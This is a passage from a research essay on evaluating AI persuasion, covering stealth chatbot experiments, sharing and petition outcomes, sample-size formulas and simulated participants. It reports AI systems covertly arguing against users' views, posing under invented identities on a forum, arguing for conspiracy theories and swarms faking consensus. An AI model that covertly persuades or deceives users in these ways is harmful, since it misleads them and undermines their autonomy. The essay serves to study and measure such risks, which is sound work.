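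A cheaper check is to include a claim so silly that almost nobody could believe it. *Do you really believe that?* presented a farcical conspiracy theory to a representative sample of 810 New Zealanders, as one of two ways to identify insincere respondents. This check can identify jokers and careless respondents, but it can miss loyal partisans, who have no reason to endorse a silly theory that does nothing for their party.

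Expressive responding biases estimates of belief change when the conversation itself changes how much people exaggerate. If exaggeration is equal in both groups, it cancels out of the treatment effect. But a model that made people angry at the other party could raise their agreement with a false claim by eight points, of which five were loyalty and three were belief. The evaluator would report all eight points as belief change, and safeguards aimed at correcting false beliefs might do little about the five that came from loyalty.

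### Evidence about AI

There is very little direct evidence that AI models increase identity signalling. In the experiments described so far, none of those in which people talked with an AI compared what they would say publicly and anonymously. One strategy in the petition experiments described people as the kind who act on their values, but it appealed to their self-image and was not among the most effective.

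The posts that Costello and colleagues collected are mild evidence against signalling. When a model argued for a conspiracy theory, posting in support of it rose far less than belief did. If people had been eager to show allegiance to the believers, one might have expected posting to rise more. But the participants were undecided about their theories and had no particular community to impress, so the study was poorly suited to detecting signalling.

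The evidence is better for the step before coordination, when people come to think that many others agree. In the experiment by Dash and colleagues, AI paraphrases made a campaign's claims seem more widely accepted without significantly changing belief in them. This resembles the man who thinks the rumour is nonsense but concludes that his neighbours are ready to march. The researchers did not test whether anyone then acted.

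Coordinated AI accounts could create that impression on a much larger scale. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that groups of AI agents with lasting identities could enter online communities, adapt to their members and fake a consensus. They argue from what the technology allows and do not measure its effect on people. The danger they describe doesn't depend on any single conversation being persuasive, so testing one model with one participant at a time would not detect it.

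Propagandists already use AI to write partisan material. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a Russia-linked website that began using AI tools. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The usual measure, belief change, would therefore show little or no gain per article. But the greater number of articles would give hostile partisans more to choose from, if Osmundsen and colleagues are right that they search for material to use against opponents. Nobody has shown that readers shared more as a result.

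### Comparing public and anonymous answers

An evaluator could test for signalling directly by randomly varying two things, whether a participant has a persuasive conversation or a neutral one, and whether other people will see what the participant says afterwards. The table gives invented results for the share of people who endorse a false claim:

| | After a neutral conversation | After a persuasive conversation | Effect of the model |
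|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answer | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Answer shown to members of own party | 34% | 50% | +16 points |

The comparison of interest is:

effect on signalling = effect on public answers − effect on anonymous answers

Here, the model changed what people said in front of their party by 16 points and their anonymous answers by 6. The 6 points are the best estimate of the change in sincere belief. The other 10 depend on having an audience, so a test that collected only anonymous answers would miss them.

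Participants should not learn who will see their answer until the conversation has ended. If they knew beforehand, they might listen or argue differently, and the two groups would not have had the same experience. The wording of the question and the consequences of answering also have to be the same for both groups, so that only the audience differs.

People may answer differently in public than they do anonymously because they are declaring an allegiance, but they may also want to avoid an argument or, as in Altay and colleagues' experiments, protect their reputation for accuracy. Adding a third audience of strangers with mixed politics would help separate these explanations. If the model raises endorsement in front of the person's own party but not in front of a mixed group, loyalty is the most likely explanation. The evaluator should also report results for strong partisans separately,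 because opposite reactions can cancel out.

Participants must also believe that the anonymous answers are anonymous, which is difficult when a recruitment company knows who they are. One solution is a list experiment. Half the participants see four harmless statements and the other half see the same four plus the sensitive claim, and everyone says only how many they agree with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% agree with the sensitive claim, but the researchers can't tell which individuals do. This method gives a much less precise estimate than asking directly.

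Even without a list, the design needs a large sample. Splitting participants into four groups instead of two and taking a difference between two differences doubles the margin of error, so matching the precision of an ordinary two-group test takes four times as many people. If around 40% of people endorse the claim, an evaluator would need about 3,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect on signalling. The usual design would need about 750 to detect a model effect of the same size, and Google used 610 to test Gemini 3 Pro.

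## Whether persuasive encounters happen outside the laboratory

In all the experiments described so far in which people talked with an AI, the researchers made sure that the conversation took place, usually by paying participants. Outside a study, a chatbot has to attract people's attention first. If hardly anyone talks with it, the conversation's effect matters much less, whether a test measures that effect by counting signatures or by recording opinions.

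Researchers who run these experiments have raised the problem themselves. The *Levers* study described a critical bottleneck in people's willingness to sustain political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the engagement they saw in their petition experiments may be hard to reproduce without a paid survey. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory experiments measure acceptance among people who are guaranteed to receive the message.

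### Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested both steps together. The researchers built a chatbot platform that resembled ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5 for harder tasks. In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them enrolled.

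For the first four weeks, participants got used to the platform. The researchers paid them to complete weekly tasks on it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and people who already used another chatbot could bring their preferences with them. Average trust in the platform rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

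| Group | People | Chatbot during the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Secretly argued against their view | Neutral topic |
| Single conversation | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against their view |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Neutral topic |

Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone) as the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. The stealth chatbot had instructions to mention the policy at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. It argued for the policy with opponents and against it with supporters.

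At the end, participants rated three statements about basic income. The researchers also treated answers to one of them, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as votes in an imaginary ballot, counting support as a yes and any other answer as a no.

| Shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three-item scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
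| Imaginary ballot | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden arguments' effect on the scale was barely statistically significant in a preregistered one-sided test. On the ballot measure, the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero.

### Few encounters, and weak ones

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Ordinary use would produce even less exposure. The researchers paid participants for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which nearly doubled that share.

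But rarity explains only part of the result. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on people who never heard such an argument, the effect on those who did was:

effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

So even if the chatbot had reached everyone, the effect would only have doubled, to about a fifth of the open conversation's. The remaining fivefold difference comes from what happened in the encounters. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and the user had come to talk about something else. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

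Timing also exaggerates the contrast. Participants answered the final questions straight after the open conversation, but some had last encountered a hidden argument weeks before. Among people whose chats had an opening for a hidden argument in the last 24 hours, the stealth effect was 0.099, though these people may differ from the rest. In the *Levers* study, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.14, still four times the overall stealth effect. Velez and colleagues had planned a later survey that could have measured this, but cancelled it because the first stealth effect was so small.

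Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In an earlier trial on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either covertly argued for social media's benefits or gave a balanced account. The covert argument moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion was much easier once people were already discussing the subject.

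A company could push harder, but users might object. Even with this restrained instruction, the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and said they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend (0.11 standard deviations in each case). They didn't send significantly fewer messages during the experiment, perhaps because they were earning money for using it.

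### What the experiment leaves open about action

Velez and colleagues report only one behaviour as an outcome, the number of messages. Their other outcomes are attitudes to basic income and AI, trust, and ratings of the chatbot. Participants had no chance to share an argument, sign a petition or donate.

The findings about exposure still apply to those outcomes, since people can't repeat an argument the chatbot never made to them. The finding that the arguments had little effect is harder to extend, particularly to mobilisation. The chatbot always argued against what the participant already thought, so it never encouraged supporters of basic income to act on their support. In the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from strong supporters.

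A few words may also mobilise someone they could not persuade, as with the Facebook message that raised turnout in 2010. A chatbot that told sympathetic users about a rally or a registration deadline might have a similar effect, though it might also arouse more suspicion than a passing remark about economic policy. An experiment could test this by having a chatbot with the hidden instruction talk to people who already agree, then recording what they do.

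The small change in belief is more reassuring about sharing. When models argued for conspiracy theories, people's willingness to post rose less than their belief did, so a barely detectable shift in opinion seems unlikely to produce many new posts by itself.

### The sceptics' case

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and concludes that success in studies does not carry over to the real world. Both accept the laboratory evidence, including Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI raises more money than professional canvassers.

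The best evidence on their side is how rarely people respond to an AI that contacts them about politics:

| Approach | People contacted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook adverts offering a small payment to discuss politics with an AI | 8,000 | 73 people (0.9%) held at least two turns |
| AI text messages before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election | Over 1.1 million | Over 10,000 (0.9%) replied |
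| AI text messages from a campaign in the 2026 midterms | Not given | 1.7% replied |

The Facebook figures come from researchers at Yale and are cited here from *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu that summarises a *Science* news feature. Even these people were compensated for their time, so willingness to talk politics with a strange chatbot unpaid may be lower.

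Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) uses figures from Defend Our Courts, the group that sent the messages in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group targeted undecided voters, and its count doesn't separate long conversations from one-word replies. Taylor's easy win is not evidence that the chatbot helped.

For the midterm campaign, Tadepalli cites CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, an October 2026 report on the growing number of candidates using such bots. Tadepalli adds that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At these rates, contacting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of at least an hour. Much shorter conversations can also affect behavior, since those of about seven minutes increased signing in the petition experiments.

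Announcing an intention to persuade may deter people from taking part. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), persuasive outreach made people in the UK less willing to do so. The US estimate was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance. In both countries, people saw persuasive outreach as a greater threat to their freedom.

Citing the Wesleyan Media Project, Tadepalli also says that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertising in the midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost heavily. Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, but a late swing caused by AI should have favoured Republicans. Abroad, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on influence operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale for how far they spread. Some of them had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

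*Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025) gives another reason to expect small effects. In an election, someone persuaded in one direction will soon hear arguments for the other, and whatever led them to their original view is likely to influence them again.

AI may still have a cost advantage. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could then persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That would be a useful saving, but far short of the nearly free mass persuasion that some people fear.

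### What the sceptics' evidence can't detect

The midterm results are weak evidence about chatbots. An advert made with AI doesn't hold a conversation, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without theirs. If the adverts changed minds weeks before the election, the polls would already reflect the effect. A four-point polling error could also hide a one-point effect in either direction.

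Even a chatbot that worked well would have an effect that is hard to see in election results. If the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had shifted by 21 points, as people did in the open conversation about basic income, that would be 2,100 votes, or about 0.2% of the people contacted. No poll could detect a change that small. An effect could therefore exist without being noticed, but it would matter only in a close race.

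OpenAI's reports cover only operations that the company caught, so an operation that passed for genuine opinion would be less likely to appear in them. The first report also dates from 2024, when models were much less capable.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch's best guess is that AI persuasion, broadly defined, falls between that of an average person and that of an average professional. But Linch also describes a covert experiment on ChangeMyView, in which researchers from Zurich posted comments written by GPT-4o under invented identities, including a trauma counsellor. The AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The forum's users had not signed up for a study, though they use the forum because they want others to argue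 with them.

### People who start the conversation themselves

A campaign has to interrupt people to reach them, while users of a popular chatbot start the conversation themselves. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when elections and voting made up about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75%, and requests for advice on how to vote made up only 0.01%. On a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a week, these shares would mean 510,000 conversations about elections and voting and 10,000 requests for voting advice.

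Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics to be the most politically engaged, whose attitudes are the hardest to change. This eases concern about persuasion but not about mobilisation, because people with strong views may need only a little encouragement to act on them.

People also ask chatbots to help them make choices, and the answer itself can influence what they choose. Huxiu mentions an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books and 68% of people chose it. If they would otherwise have split evenly, the recommendation moved 18% of them. Most people care less about which book they get than about how they vote, but an AI could use the same method to steer them toward a product, a charity or a news source. A test that measured only beliefs could miss this effect, since people can accept a recommendation without having held a view beforehand.

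### People who never spoke to a chatbot

Low engagement limits how many people an AI can persuade directly, but those few can pass on what they heard. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people were more open to a message opposing their views, and more willing to share its ideas, when they believed an AI wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues found that labeling messages as AI-written had no significant effect on sharing, so the greater willingness to share may depend on the message opposing the reader's views.

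Operators can also publish what the AI writes instead of having it talk with people. Tadepalli describes hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. Even if they didn't, such accounts could make a view seem more widely held, as AI paraphrases did in the experiment by Dash and colleagues.

Stafford's point about opposing messages is also less reassuring when the outcome is action. Two campaigns that each shift 1,000 people's opinions by the same amount in opposite directions leave average opinion unchanged, but if each brings 1,000 angry supporters to the same square, the result is a crowd of 2,000.

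### A formula for the total effect

The sceptics' argument and the replies to it concern different parts of one sum:

total effect = (people reached × share who engage × effect per encounter) + onward spread

Onward spread covers the effect on people who see what the chatbot's users pass on. For a single round of sharing, it is:

onward spread = extra people who share × readers per share × effect per reader

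Suppose a campaign wants signatures on a petition and can use either of two models. It texts a million people, and 1% of them talk with the model (both numbers are invented). Model A gets more signatures than Model B but gives people nothing they want to share, while more of Model B's users post about the petition afterwards.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (1,000,000 × 1%) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
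| Rise in signing | 20 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Signatures from conversations | 2,000 | 500 |
| Rise in sharing | 0 | 10 percentage points |
| Extra posts | 0 | 1,000 |
| Readers, at 200 per post | 0 | 200,000 |
| Signatures from readers, at 1% | 0 | 2,000 |
| Total extra signatures | 2,000 | 2,500 |

Model B's direct effect is a quarter of model A's, but its total is larger. This result depends heavily on how many readers sign. To match model A's total, model B needs 0.75% of the posts' 200,000 readers to sign, which is 1,500 signatures. If only 0.1% signed, the posts would add 200 signatures, and model B's total would be 700, far below model A's.

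Readers may share the posts again, which can restore its lead. If each post leads to R further posts on average, and R is below 1, the total number of posts is:

total posts = first posts ÷ (1 − R)

If R is 0.5, 1,000 posts become 2,000, and if R is 0.9, they become 10,000. Those 10,000 posts would reach 2 million readers if no two reached the same person. Even if only 0.1% of those readers signed, they would add 2,000 signatures and bring model B's total to 2,500 again. Most posts spread much less than this, so onward sharing probably adds few signatures in a typical case but a great many in a few cases.

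A weak effect on many people can also change more answers than a strong effect on a few. If hidden arguments in a chatbot with 100 million users moved 1% of them, as on the imaginary ballot, a million people would change their answer. An open conversation that moved 21% of participants would need 4.8% of users to take part to match that. At the 0.9% engagement rate found in Wisconsin, it would change about 190,000 answers. The one-point estimate is too uncertain to support a forecast, and it comes from people with a financial reason to keep using the chatbot. But the calculation shows why Velez and colleagues, who found the effect to be small, still say it could matter in a close election.

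In the petition example, low engagement reduces the number of signatures each model produces, but model B still produces more. If only 0.1% of people replied, model A would produce 200 signatures and model B 250. The sceptics' evidence therefore gives us reason to expect less harm from either model, but it doesn't justify comparing them by opinion ratings alone.

The ranking can change when people are more willing to talk with one model than another. A model that raised signing by 10 percentage points and kept 3% of people talking would collect 3,000 signatures from the same million texts, 1,000 more than model A. In an experiment that paid everyone to finish the conversation, it would appear half as effective as model A.

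## A set of outcome measures for future evaluations

An evaluator could detect most of the effects described so far by keeping the usual experiment and recording more. Some participants would still talk with a model that argues for one side, and others would talk with it about something neutral. Afterwards, the evaluator would measure four outcomes instead of one:

| Outcome | Task | Statistic | Comparison group | Main weakness |
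|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Rate a statement from 0 to 100 | Difference in average second rating, adjusted for the first | Neutral conversation | Misses people who act without changing their minds |
| Sharing | Write a post, then choose which of ten mock posts to pass on | Stance-weighted sharing, the rate of sharing false posts, and sharing discernment | Neutral conversation | People share less than they say they will |
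| Action | Sign a petition or give away part of a bonus | Difference in the percentage who complete every step | Neutral conversation | Small acts may not predict serious ones |
| Signalling | Endorse a claim anonymously or in front of one's own party | Effect on public answers minus effect on anonymous ones | Neutral conversation, with the same audiences | Needs a very large sample |

Another group could read a short written argument, which would show how much of the effect depends on conversation. A separate group could talk with the developer's previous model, which would show whether the new one is more dangerous.

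Researchers have already tried most of these tasks. Costello and colleagues scored posts that people wrote before and after a conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues counted signatures and donations, and Akbulut and colleagues followed an opinion rating with two behavioural tasks. None of these studies measured all four outcomes. The signalling test is still a proposal, as are the early baseline survey, the rule for ordering the tasks and the group sessions described below.

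Belief change stays in the set because a small sample can detect it and it helps explain the other results. If a model gets more people to sign without changing their belief ratings, it is probably mobilising people who already agreed, and correcting its false claims will do little. If both signing and ratings rise, corrections may help. Ratings can also detect a false belief years before it affects what someone does.

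### One participant's session

Suppose the topic is a petition to limit self-service tills in supermarkets. In a survey a week before the experiment, Anna, a hypothetical participant, rates twenty statements on different subjects, including the petition's demand (70 out of 100) and a false claim about how many jobs the tills have destroyed (40). The evaluator can see from her answers that she already supports the petition, and needs this information to report results for supporters and non-supporters separately. Asking a week early and including other subjects makes it harder for her to guess the study's purpose.

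On the day, a computer randomly decides whether Anna talks with the model about tills or travel. It makes separate draws for supporters and non-supporters so that the tills and travel groups contain the same mix of both. It also picks the order of her tasks.

Anna is assigned to the conversation about tills, which lasts about ten minutes. The evaluator keeps the transcript because it can contain signs of readiness to act that the ratings don't capture. For example, one participant in Costello and colleagues' second study started out 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. While GPT-4o argued for the theory, the participant wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power". The participant's confidence rose to 99% after the conversation and fell to 10% after a correction.

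Anna's first task is the petition. She can skip it or sign it on a separate page with her name and email address. She then completes the sharing, belief and signalling tasks. She isn't told who will see her signalling answer until she reaches that task.

The evaluator then tells Anna what the model was trying to do, and a second AI rebuts the model's false claims, as in Costello and colleagues' studies. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure people understood. If the petition is real, Anna should also be able to withdraw her signature, since she didn't know the model was trying to get it.

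Correcting only the topic of the conversation may not be enough. In Costello and colleagues' first study, people who heard arguments for one conspiracy theory also came to believe more in others the model had not discussed. Their trust in generative AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, more than it did among people whose theory the AI had debunked. Evaluators should check related beliefs and trust in AI after the correction, and offer further help to anyone who remains misled.

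A month later, Anna answers the belief question again and gets another chance to act. The evaluator wants to measure how long the effect lasts, but an effective correction removes it, and leaving people misinformed for a month would be hard to justify. The evaluator could measure duration with accurate arguments about matters of opinion, which need no correction, and use the follow-up on false claims only to check that the correction has lasted.

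### How the order of tasks can change the results

Anna's tasks come in random order because one answer can affect the next. A belief question just before a sharing task could act as an accuracy prompt, making people less willing to share falsehoods and hiding some of the model's effect on sharing.

Suppose 30% of people would share a false post after a neutral conversation and 40% after a persuasive one. If everyone rates whether the post's claim is true before deciding whether to share it, those figures might fall to 20% and 24%, reducing the estimated effect from 10 percentage points to 4. The comparison is still fair because both groups rated the claim, but it now measures how the model affects people who have just thought about accuracy.

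Both Costello and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate their beliefs a second time before the behavioural tasks. This order could have affected what participants did, since someone who has just declared strong support for a cause may feel obliged to sign its petition. Neither study can measure the size of this effect, because all participants answered in the same order.

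Evaluators can avoid this by basing the main result for each outcome only on people who did that task first. Anna would count towards the main result for signing but not for belief. Each outcome then has its own random group, whose members haven't just answered a question about another outcome. The week's delay after the baseline survey is also meant to keep earlier questions from affecting later answers, although nobody knows how long the effect of an accuracy question lasts.

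Anna's later answers are still useful because they show whether she signed without believing the false claim. Comparing people who did a task first with people who did it last also measures the order effect. If that effect is negligible, researchers can use everyone's answers in later evaluations and recruit fewer people.

### How many people a test needs

For a yes-or-no outcome such as signing, the standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

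n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions who would sign in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). If 20% sign after a neutral conversation and 25% after a persuasive one:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² = 7.84 × 139 ≈ 1,090

The number grows quickly as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by its square:

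| Comparison | People per group |
|---|---|
| Neutral conversation 20%, model 25% | 1,090 |
| Older model 25%, newer model 30% | 1,250 |
| Older model 25%, newer model 27% | 7,540 |

A developer can therefore find out before a release whether a model gets people to act, but would need about 15,000 participants to show that it does so 2 percentage points more often than its predecessor. If Google had split its 610 participants evenly between Gemini 3 Pro and the flashcards, it could have reliably detected an increase from 20% only if the increase was at least about 10 points.

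Detecting a change in belief ratings takes far fewer people than detecting a change in action. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each person's two ratings correlate at 0.8, detecting a five-point change takes about 140 people per group. This helps explain why evaluators have relied on ratings, and why a test with just enough people to detect a change in belief is usually too small to detect a change in action.

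Splitting the results by prior agreement requires a larger sample. If 30% of participants are strong supporters, the evaluator needs to recruit about 3,600 people per group to get 1,090 strong supporters in each. The evaluator can reduce this number by using the baseline survey to invite a larger share of strong supporters, then weighting the overall results to correct for it.

Without that split, the whole protocol would need roughly 7,600 people, with about 280 doing the belief task first, 2,200 each for sharing and signing, and 3,000 for signalling. Paying them £12 an hour for 25 minutes would cost about £38,000, plus the recruitment company's fees. Hackenburg and colleagues collected more than twice as many responses in their two petition experiments, so a sample of this size is practical.

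### Profiles, main outcomes and thresholds

Developers have good reason not to reduce these results to a single score. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, using AI in place of human participants. Seven models came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between rankings on different tests was only 0.25, and among the five most advanced models it was zero.

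Refusals explain some of the disagreement between tests. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. In a test that asked models to support false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim 64% of the time. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. A very persuasive model can therefore score low because it usually declines.

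Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk, and reporting refusals separately. Suppose one model agrees to manipulate in every conversation and raises signing by 4 percentage points, while another agrees in only a fifth of them but raises signing by 20 points when it does. Both average 4 points across all conversations, but the second model is more worrying if a determined user can reword the request until it agrees.

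A developer who reports a profile of a dozen results can emphasise the reassuring ones. Running several tests also makes false alarms more likely. Four independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 19% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). The usual solution is to name one main outcome before collecting data, and that outcome should match the harm the evaluator most fears. For example, a test for fraud could measure donations, a test for misinformation could measure how many false posts people share, and a test for mobilisation could measure signatures from existing supporters.

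An unexpected result on a secondary outcome should still lead to a second experiment with new participants, because in a safety test, missing a dangerous model is usually worse than a false alarm. Averaging that result with the other outcomes could hide the effect the measure was included to detect.

Evaluators have not agreed on a threshold for any of these outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 has already surpassed skilled humans at eliciting charity donations in written chat, so a released model whose effects the developer has been able to observe may be a more useful reference than a skilled human. The reference should stay fixed, because otherwise small increases from one model to the next could add up to a large one without any model crossing the threshold.

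Suppose the threshold is a signing rate 8 percentage points above the reference model's. In a test with 600 people per group, the new model's rate is 4 points higher, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the true figure could be as high as 9 points. The developer should treat the model as below the threshold only if the whole range is below it. With 2,400 people per group, the same result would give a range of about 1.5 to 6.5 points, and the model would pass. Under this rule, a small test makes it harder for a developer to clear a model.

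Some effects that matter will be too small to detect in an evaluation before release. One extra signature per hundred conversations would add up to 10,000 over a million, but detecting a rise in the signing rate from 20% to 21% takes about 25,500 people per group. Developers would have to look for effects of that size after release, in how people use the model.

### Whether an influence is harmful at all

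These four outcomes measure how much a model influences people, but not whether the influence is bad for them. Someone who changes their mind because a chatbot explained how a tax works may be better off. An evaluator can check whether people's beliefs about factual claims became more accurate, but can't do the same for policy opinions because there is no set of correct answers to compare them with.

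*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard based on deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses policies in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers record participants' opinions before and after. People who disagree about a policy can still accept that this is a fair way to form a view of it, so the change in opinion can serve as a benchmark for other kinds of influence.

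Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed the proposals and the rest discussed travel. After the policy conversations, but not the travel ones, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls.

The polls also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the chatbots left it about the same. This may be because models tend to tell people what they want to hear, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

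An evaluator could use the benchmark to decide which results to investigate. If deliberation raised support for a proposal by 0.6 points and a model lowered it by 0.5, researchers should read the conversations to find out why. The model might have been misleading, or it might have had better information than the poll's briefing material. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls. They are especially concerned about divergences that benefit the model's developer, and half of their twelve topics were about how chatbots should behave.

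The benchmark is better suited to models in ordinary use than to the persuasion tests described above. A model instructed to argue for one side will push people that way regardless of where deliberation would have led them, so a match only means that the evaluator happened to pick the side the citizens chose. The benchmark also needs recent polls. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

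DeliberationBench measures opinions but not actions. Poll organisers could extend it by offering participants real petitions to sign before and after they deliberate. If informed discussion made people less willing to sign a petition and a chatbot made them more willing, the chatbot's effect would be suspect even if both groups gave the same opinion ratings.

### Ethics, realism and speed

The most basic objection is that researchers are not allowed to cause the harm they want to predict. Akbulut and colleagues responded by inventing the charities, investment funds and food supplements in their study, so that participants risked little more than part of a small bonus. They argue that minor harm to individuals can also be a warning sign, because it could add up to serious harm across a society. Using invented scenarios suits fraud better than violence, because people would not treat any harmless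 version of violence as real.

The experiments also depend on hiding the model's aim from participants, at least until the end, and a company has a commercial interest in the results. An internal board chaired by independent academics supervised Akbulut and colleagues' research. An outside board would be a stronger safeguard for any test used to decide whether a product goes on sale.

Mock tasks are weaker evidence than real ones. People give up nothing by sharing a post that nobody will see, and they may suspect that a charity they have never heard of doesn't exist. An evaluator can measure the difference on harmless topics by randomly giving some people a real petition and others a mock version. If a model raises mock signing by 20 percentage points and real signing by 5, mock results on more dangerous topics probably overstate the risk too. The ratio could differ between models, so the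 evaluator should measure it again from time to time.

Studies with people are also slow, and developers release models often. But evaluators can do much of the work before a new model exists, including writing the tasks, getting ethical approval and surveying a pool of volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues have published testing materials that others can adapt. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that developers can test a model before its final safety training, which measures its ability without the refusals. That would let evaluators start earlier, but they would still need to test the released version, because the *Levers* study found that post-training can make a model considerably more persuasive.

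### Simulated participants

Developers could avoid much of the delay by using language models to simulate the participants. Whether this works depends on what they want to predict. The strongest evidence for it concerns average effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such simulations, cites research in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated with the real effects at about 0.85 to 0.94.

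That is impressive, but the experiments covered many subjects, and it is easier to predict which of two very different experiments will have the larger effect than which of two capable chatbots will get more signatures.

Simulations of individuals are much less accurate. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to predict their answers to new ones. Across 164 outcomes, including willingness to share misinformation, the correlation with the real answers averaged 0.20. Averaging over all the simulated people gave an estimate about as accurate as asking ten real people. The simulated answers also varied too little, which is a problem for a test meant to find the few people a model strongly affects.

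*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from the ChangeMyView forum, where one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. When judging each reply separately, the models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A human might not do much better at predicting a stranger's reaction, but the models also systematically gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A test that uses models to simulate people could therefore underrate a chatbot that persuades by stirring up anger or sympathy.

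Predicting how much a conversation will change someone's beliefs seems somewhat easier. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, sometimes while it pursued a hidden aim. Other models predicted how much each person's belief had changed, and their predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. Automated checks for manipulative tactics did not predict the size of the change.

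Simulations of behaviour and sharing can be badly wrong. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) compared how about 1,100 Americans and simulated people responded to messages about the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, real people's willingness to share information changed by less than 0.01. It changed by up to 0.07 in simulations based on real participants, and by 0.16 to 0.26 in simulations of invented people.

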